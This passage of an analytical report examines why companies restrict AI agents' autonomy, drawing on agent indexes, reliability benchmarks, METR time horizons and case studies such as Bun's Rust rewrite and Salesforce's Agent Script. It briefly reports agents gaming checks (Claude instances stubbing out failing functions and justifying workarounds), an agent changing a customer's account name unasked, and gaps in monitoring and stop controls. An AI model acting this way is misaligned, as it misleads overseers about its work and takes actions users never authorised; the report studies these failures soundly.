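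Standard chat assistants, which wait for the next message after each set of actions, were at levels 1 to 3. The five browser agents were at levels 4 to 5, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, gave users almost no way to steer the agent while it worked. Enterprise platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing an agent, because the customer chose the triggers, actions and restrictions, with some help from AI. Once deployed, these agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. On six platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent that finished its task with no person involved.

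The scale can give the same rating to a tightly scripted workflow and an open loop. For example, if someone removed the Slack message from the invoice template in n8n, one of those six platforms, the workflow would run from start to finish without a person and could count as level 5. But code would still set the order of the steps, and the model would only extract the fields. A browser agent at level 5 chooses each click itself. The high levels of deployed enterprise agents are therefore compatible with the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which 16 of 20 teams used structured workflows.

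Staufer and colleagues also recorded the controls that each product documented:

| Control | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Coding or command-line agent asks before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 |
| Browser agent asks only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 |
| User can watch critical actions live in a "watch mode" | 5 |
| User sees a detailed record of actions and the model's reasoning | 10 |
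| User sees summarised reasoning but no detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| Documentation describes a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Agent runs on its own, with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

The low numbers for approval leave out some products that also ask for it, such as HubSpot Breeze, which asks by default but isn't a coding or browser agent. The numbers show that developers tend to reserve approval for actions that could do harm. ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase, while Comet continues without asking once it has started. The overall tendency resembles the pattern in Anthropic's API data, where agents generally had less autonomy in riskier work.

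The gaps in monitoring and stop controls are more surprising. The four products without a documented way to stop the agent were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a customer could stop an agent only by stopping all of its agents at once or by withdrawing that agent from use. If the shop's refund agent started paying the same customer repeatedly, the owner might also have to shut down the agent that answers delivery questions. Because of this, a cautious company might keep approvals in place, as the tooling explanation predicts.

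The Index only includes products with a minimum level of autonomy, so it can't show how much autonomy a typical agent has or whether agents with less are rare. A product had to reach at least level 2, make three or more tool calls on its own, and be able to change things as well as read them. It also had to be available to the public and useful for general tasks. These rules exclude many of the agents that companies build for themselves, such as the read-only system for diagnosing faults and the assistant for insurance approvals in the interviews by Pan and colleagues.

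The Index rates platforms on their most capable setup, which can also be far from ordinary use. Its entry for Claude Code, for example, gives a range of levels 1 to 4, and level 4 applies when the user has turned on automatic approval. In Anthropic's logs, only about 20% of newer users' sessions ran with full auto-approval. Enterprise platforms have no comparable public logs, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers use the settings behind the ratings of 4 and 5. The Index also describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, more than seven months before Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in Claude Code.

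The AI Agent Index is stronger evidence about what a buyer can find out. According to its *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 products had frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that develop their own models. Only nine of the 30 products documented a sandbox or similar isolation, and seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described optional guardrails but no isolation.

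Developers may share more with paying customers than they publish. When Staufer and colleagues asked developers to check their entries, only four gave substantive comments. But a company that relied on public information would usually have found no test of how its agent behaved with real tools, so it would have had to test the agent itself or have people check the agent's work. Under both the tooling and assurance explanations, we would expect such a company to set tight limits, even if the agent rarely made mistakes.

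## Measured reliability of agents on repeated and long tasks

An agent's failure rate depends heavily on the length of its task. If the model explanation is right, tests should show that agents fail often enough to make long unsupervised runs too risky, and simple arithmetic suggests that tests would show this.

Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the agent never repairs them. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. A 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 100-step run succeeds only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. Fortune's *AI agents not living up to the hype* (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that when an agent with a 1% error rate plans over 5,000 steps, whether its answer is correct becomes "random". Under the assumptions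 above, the chance that all 5,000 steps succeed is practically zero.

By this arithmetic, it would make sense to limit an agent with a 1% error rate to about ten steps, similar to the limit most builders reported to Pan and colleagues. But real agents can repair their errors, and their failures are not independent.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer asked a computer shop's agent about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". The shop's database spelled the name as one word, so the search found nothing. Several models told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, this kind of recovery raises its chance of completing 100 steps from about 37% to about 61% when it repairs half of its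 errors, and to about 90% when it repairs nine in ten. But an agent can't undo a refund already paid to the wrong person, so a company may gain more from requiring approval before payments than from capping the number of steps.

Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose the online shop's refund agent gets 1% of its steps wrong overall, but all the errors occur in the 5% of cases that involve a return from abroad, where it gets one step in five wrong. If each case takes 100 steps, the agent fails on nearly all the foreign returns and none of the others, so about 95% of runs succeed. The shop could send every foreign return to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. But when failures cluster, retrying doesn't help much, because the agent will probably make the same mistake.

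### What a 90% success rate leaves out

An agent with a 90% chance of doing a task correctly on each independent attempt has about a 43% chance of doing it correctly eight times in a row. Researchers call the chance of success on all *k* attempts pass^k.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of cases correctly. The first has a 10% chance of failing each time, whatever the case. The second always succeeds on nine of ten equally common kinds of case and always fails on the tenth. If each agent is given the same randomly chosen case eight times, the chance of getting all eight right (pass^8) is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

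METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A shop seldom receives the same case eight times, but the difference between the two agents affects how much it can learn from testing. One correct run shows that the second agent can handle that kind of case, while the first could pass the same test and fail on an identical case the next day.

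### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from accuracy, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide reliability into four parts:

- For consistency, they run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used.
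- For robustness, they reword the instructions, make tools fail or change the format of the data, and measure how much accuracy the agent loses.
- For predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare the answers with the results.
- For safety, a language model reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rates how harmful they are.

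The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, as does an agent that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic errors.

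The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 models released over 24 months. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which they could issue refunds and cancel bookings.

In a preprint from a Princeton project, agents' accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, while their reliability rose by 0.03, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*. These figures are out of date. The project's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains that an error in the preprint's formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results. The agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file on their own system or on public websites. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version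 and still found only small gains in reliability. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The dashboard's scores for the least and most accurate agents show what lies behind the overall figure:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistent outcomes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
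| Consistency, including actions and resources | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes because it usually failed the same tasks every time. Counting repeated failure as consistency is reasonable for studying the pattern of failures, but a company wants consistent success. We can use the table to estimate how often an agent would succeed on the same task twice in a row. This is the average of *p*², and the formula for consistent outcomes implies that it equals the accuracy minus a quarter of the shortfall from a perfect consistency score. The least accurate agent would succeed twice in a row roughly one time in ten and the most accurate roughly three times in four, although their consistency scores were nearly the same.

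Most of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate agent can score higher on predictability without being any better at predicting when it is likely to fail.

Agents were poor at recognising their own failures, which is the most important finding for a company that wants to reduce human checks. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no use in identifying the tasks they had got wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that sent only the agent's least confident refunds to clerks would miss many of the wrong ones. It would need a separate judge model or a person to find them, even if the agent were right most of the time. This gives some support to the assurance explanation, since a company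 can't easily show that its controls work if it doesn't know which cases need them.

Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench, although the newest models broke the rules less often. Most models also coped well with tool failures, but the test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues set 20% of calls to fail, but the procedure they describe retries each failed call up to three times. By their stated probabilities, the agent would have to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions caused larger drops in accuracy for some models, particularly on GAIA. This matters in customer service, where people describe the same problem in many ways.

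The study tested one agent design on each of two benchmarks, so a company's own agent could do better or worse. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues also used the setting that makes a model's output vary least, which they acknowledge may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

### How long a task can be

METR directly measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on each task, usually runs an agent on the same task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it.

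In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure is best read as a minimum. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. For the model to succeed four times in five instead of half the time, tasks must therefore be about a fifth as long or less.

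Few shops would let an agent pay refunds unsupervised if it failed one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would roughly imply an 80% horizon of five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The reported 80% horizon is shorter than this estimate, and a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two reported values, gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Both 99% estimates could be far off, but they suggest that even this model may reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

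METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same upward trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are more pessimistic. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, they argue that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think language model agents are on track to achieve it. They also expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last.

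These expectations may be closer than they look. If the failure rate on a task of fixed length halves each time the horizon doubles, a tenfold reduction always takes a little over three doublings, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. The disagreement is then mainly about how long the doublings will continue. If the doublings do continue, the model explanation predicts that companies will steadily allow longer runs on work where an occasional failure is acceptable, and will allow them much later on work where it isn't.

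METR's results may not carry over to other jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it timed also knew little about the projects beforehand, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time for the same task. But the estimates don't seem to depend heavily on the exact choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

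### Code that passes the tests but not review

Automatic scoring can also make agents look more useful than they are. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written each one. The changes were attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades each fix by running tests on the code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

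Because maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across the models, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment.

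Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and others broke different parts of the code. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also seemed to widen with newer models, but the evidence is weak, because the widening was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

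Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The review conditions also differed from ordinary ones, making it harder in some ways and easier in others for the AI-written changes to pass. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests.

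The results give companies a reason to keep reviewing code even when their agents pass most tests. Companies in VentureBeat's survey that release changes on test results alone, or plan to, risk releasing problems that the tests miss. Some of the problems come from the model, but the tooling explanation also applies because the tests didn't catch them. A company that wrote tests for its own conventions and let the agent revise its work might need fewer reviews without changing the model.

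### Do capability gaps explain the limits?

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the limits Pan and colleagues found, such as the ten-step figure, reflect real gaps in what models can do. In November and December 2025 they tested models in a simulated computer shop built by their employer, Surge AI. Each model had 150 customer support tasks to complete without human help. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. GPT-5 completed 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19%.

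Ritchie and colleagues sort the agents' failures into five levels. At the lowest, a model uses a tool incorrectly, for example by entering "gold" as a customer number when asked for customers with gold membership. The next levels are planning, adapting when something goes wrong, and keeping track of the facts. The highest is common sense. In one failure at this level, a customer asked for a refund for a package that had already arrived, and GPT-5 didn't recognise the request as a return. They report that weaker models fail mostly at the first two levels, and stronger ones at the last two.

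A 39% failure rate would justify human checks. But the study didn't limit the number of tool calls the models could make, and it didn't compare different step limits or kinds of approval. It also didn't report whether longer runs failed more often, which would be needed to justify a ten-step limit.

Some of the failures suggest that limits other than a step limit would work better. GPT-5 had already retrieved the right information when it misclassified the return, so the number of steps had little to do with that error. In another case, a customer asking for advice on a graphics card added that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim, and GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the account name. A ten-step limit might not have prevented the change, but read-only access would have, and an approval step would have let a clerk refuse it. The clearest case for a step limit was a search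 for customers who play games, in which GPT-5 went through all the August orders one day at a time. A limit would mainly have saved time and money there, which fits the task explanation.

The overall failure rate may also be a poor guide to how agents perform in production. Ritchie and colleagues designed the tasks to be challenging and gave every model the same general instructions, whereas companies can choose easier tasks, give the agent detailed instructions and use code for the parts that models do badly. They support their account of the five levels with examples and leave counting the failures at each level to future work. They also state that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro led the others by more than ten points, but by their own figures GPT-5 scored 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Surge AI also has an interest in the conclusion, because the paper recommends realistic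 training environments like the one the company built.

The tests are therefore consistent with the claim but don't prove it. They show that in late 2025 the best models made enough mistakes in a simulated support job to justify close supervision. The builders who ranked reliability as their main concern may well have been thinking of such mistakes, but Ritchie and colleagues didn't ask any company why it set its limits.

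## Companies that loosened or tightened the limits

Tests can show how often agents fail, but not why a company restricts them. To look for the reasons, we can ask whether the model, the tools around it, the need for assurance or the task had also changed when a company changed its limits. The examples below are selected cases, not a representative sample. Most come from the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to publish a success than an experiment it quietly dropped.

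### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude translate all of it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. He was the only engineer supervising the work, which took 11 days and about 50 Claude Code workflows. On 14 May 2026 he merged the result, just over a million new lines, into the project's main code.

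Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide. He then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning, and their only job was to find what was wrong with the code. At the peak, 64 instances worked at once across four copies of the project.

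None of the translated code worked at first. Later workflows used the same division of labour to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

When Sumner saw a recurring mistake, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, some instances ran commands that interfered with the others' work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, instances began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Written instructions weren't enough for tests that could use up the machine's memory, so he had the operating system cap their memory use, though the machine still crashed several times.

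The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run unchanged on the new version because it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one Linux system it had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Sumner loosened two of the five limits described earlier. The agents took thousands of actions without individual approval, and nobody reviewed all the code they wrote. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the original, but reading a million lines in 11 eight-hour days would have meant reading more than three lines a second. He kept other limits. The workflows fixed the order of the stages, and he decided when to merge.

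Sumner used a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He didn't expect it to succeed, but he changed his mind within days, when a large share of the tests began to pass. This is what the model explanation predicts. But he needed the tests to see that the model was good enough, much as the team with the Spark migration agent relies on a sandbox and automated checks. He also relied on Claude Code's support for running dozens of instances, without which he would have had to build his own system. Nobody gave an older model the same job with the same workflows, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the model.

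The task was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do. A team that asks agents to design a new product has no existing program to compare the result against.

Even so, the tests missed some errors. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that the translation had broken, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code that updated a list sat inside a check. Zig always ran it, but Rust drops that kind of check, along with everything inside it, from the version that users receive. The feature worked in developers' test versions but failed for some users. A human or AI reviewer comparing the two versions of the code line by line could easily have missed the error.

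When Sumner merged the code, he was confident enough to commit to the translation but not yet to release it, which required more assurance. Eleven rounds of automated security review followed. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the new version in June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this claim.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in making Anthropic's model look good. His estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is an untested guess. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which few companies would pay to translate a minor internal tool.

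### When reviewers can't keep up

Companies rely on people to review code changes because most changes don't come with a complete description of correct behaviour. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed at an anonymous software company when its developers began to produce far more code, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

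By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by changing how it reviewed them:

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
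|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

People were still reviewing more code than before. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number that received written comments from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

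The company doesn't seem to have singled out AI-written code as safe to leave unchecked. In any given month, a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes. The AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

The company did not get faster at careful review, either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Changes moved faster overall because a larger share of them skipped this kind of review.

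The tooling explanation fits part of this, since automated reviewers took over work that people had done. But He and colleagues don't show that the automated reviews caught as many errors. Another possible reason follows from the earlier cost formula. When reviewers have twice as many changes to handle, each careful check takes time from something else, so the cost of a check, *c*, goes up. If they respond by approving changes without reading them closely, the share of errors they catch, *d*, goes down. Both changes make review look less worthwhile, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. This could also partly explain the growth in auto-approval in Claude Code.

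The target added to the pressure because changes waiting for review didn't count towards it until they were merged.

He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of proposed changes that developers merged as essentially flat, though it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the company has made approval easier, and counting undone changes misses problems that nobody notices or that developers fix another way. Neither figure would reflect code that works today but will be hard to maintain next year.

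The researchers regard the effects they measured as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry, because the company had many new code repositories, didn't cap spending on AI tools and was already keen on AI. Their main estimate of the contribution from AI use is also only 1.46 times a developer's earlier output, rather than 2.09. Other companies may therefore feel less pressure on review, at least for now. The study can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with the tools, because the company's AI use rose steeply over the same months in which new models came out.

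### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has given agents longer jobs, while its researchers still steer many of them. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

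Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. With that much agent activity, researchers probably couldn't have approved every action.

Over roughly the previous six months, users at the company that builds the model still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also needed more steering as tasks became more complex. This supports the model explanation, because these users have good reason to let the model run alone if it can.

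The figure has several weaknesses. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI doesn't report why people intervened, so a researcher who rescued a failing run counts the same as one who had a better idea halfway through. We also can't tell how many of the tasks would have succeeded without help.

People also set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because an agent can recommend one experiment over another in a single sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it. But the division of decisions resembles the one in Claude Code, where people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the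 execution decisions.

A more capable model might not change who makes the largest decisions. OpenAI argues that the decision to pursue AI systems that rapidly improve themselves must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on democratic choices. This reasoning is closer to the assurance explanation than to one based on the agents' error rate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting fast progress, though its chief scientist called the same weekend for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

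### Salesforce moves steps back into code

In October 2025, Salesforce announced a version of Agentforce, its platform for building business agents, that combined fixed workflows with a model's own reasoning (Salesforce, 2025). The main addition was a programming language called Agent Script. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) explains that tasks such as refunds and loan applications must follow strict steps in a predictable order.

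Without a script, a developer tells the agent what to do in ordinary sentences, such as which tool to call first and which requests to refuse, and relies on the model to follow them. With Agent Script, the developer can specify which tool the agent uses, what information the tool receives, and when the conversation moves to another topic. Software turns the script into a map of the agent's possible paths, and the model interprets requests and writes replies within those paths. If the online shop used Agent Script, code could look up the order and check the purchase date before every refund.

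Salesforce's stated reason was that models don't follow instructions consistently enough. Its example is an agent that follows its instructions 95% of the time, and it calls the remaining 5% a dealbreaker for order returns. It gives no source for the 95%, so the number is best read as an illustration. Adding instructions may not help. The head of Agentforce told TechTarget that the system becomes less reliable as instructions get more complicated. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that the company considers even 90% consistency unacceptable in fields such as finance and healthcare.

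In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarises that report and quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backtracking and said it was being more intentional about how it used the models. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also disputes that the company was backtracking.

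Salesforce's own publications show that it moved towards scripted steps. The scripts are optional and Salesforce gives no figures for their use, so the publications don't show how many customers adopted them.

A company sets limits according to the error rate it expects, and Parulekar's remark suggests that Salesforce had expected too much of its agents. It could have learned from live use that they failed more often than it had thought, even though models were improving throughout 2025. This could explain why Salesforce did not loosen its limits that year, although a simple version of the model explanation predicts that it would have.

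The task explanation also applies, because a refund already has a fixed procedure. A line of code that rejects refunds above $100 costs almost nothing to run. It is worth keeping under the cost formula even if the model would break the rule only once in 10,000 cases. So long after companies have stopped asking clerks to approve each refund, they may still keep scripts for rules that are easy to write down.

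Scripts can also allow an agent to do more. According to Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, companies often restrict their agents to simple questions and low-stakes work because they lack trust in them and control over them. Suppose the shop's agent could only answer questions about deliveries until the shop added a script and let it issue refunds. The agent would have less control over the order of its steps but more power to change things, so a survey could record the shop as having either tightened or loosened its limits.

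The clearest examples of changed limits come from agents that Salesforce built for itself. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes one that quizzed sales staff on new products. Some of its quizzes were good, but others covered minor technical details useless to a salesperson. Salesforce says the agent worked well after the company added scripted controls. The account gives no scores from before or after the change, and it promotes the product that supposedly fixed the problem.

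Salesforce tightened the limits on another agent too far. It had told a customer service agent to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software. The company then forbade it to mention any other company's product, so it couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it represented Salesforce. In this account, Salesforce loosened the rule because it got in the way of the job, not because the model had improved. Both rules limited what the agent could talk about, which none of the five limits covers.

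Salesforce expects to make its scripts more flexible as agents prove reliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after unexpected problems, then restored limited access once it had improved the model's behaviour, added monitoring and given users more control.
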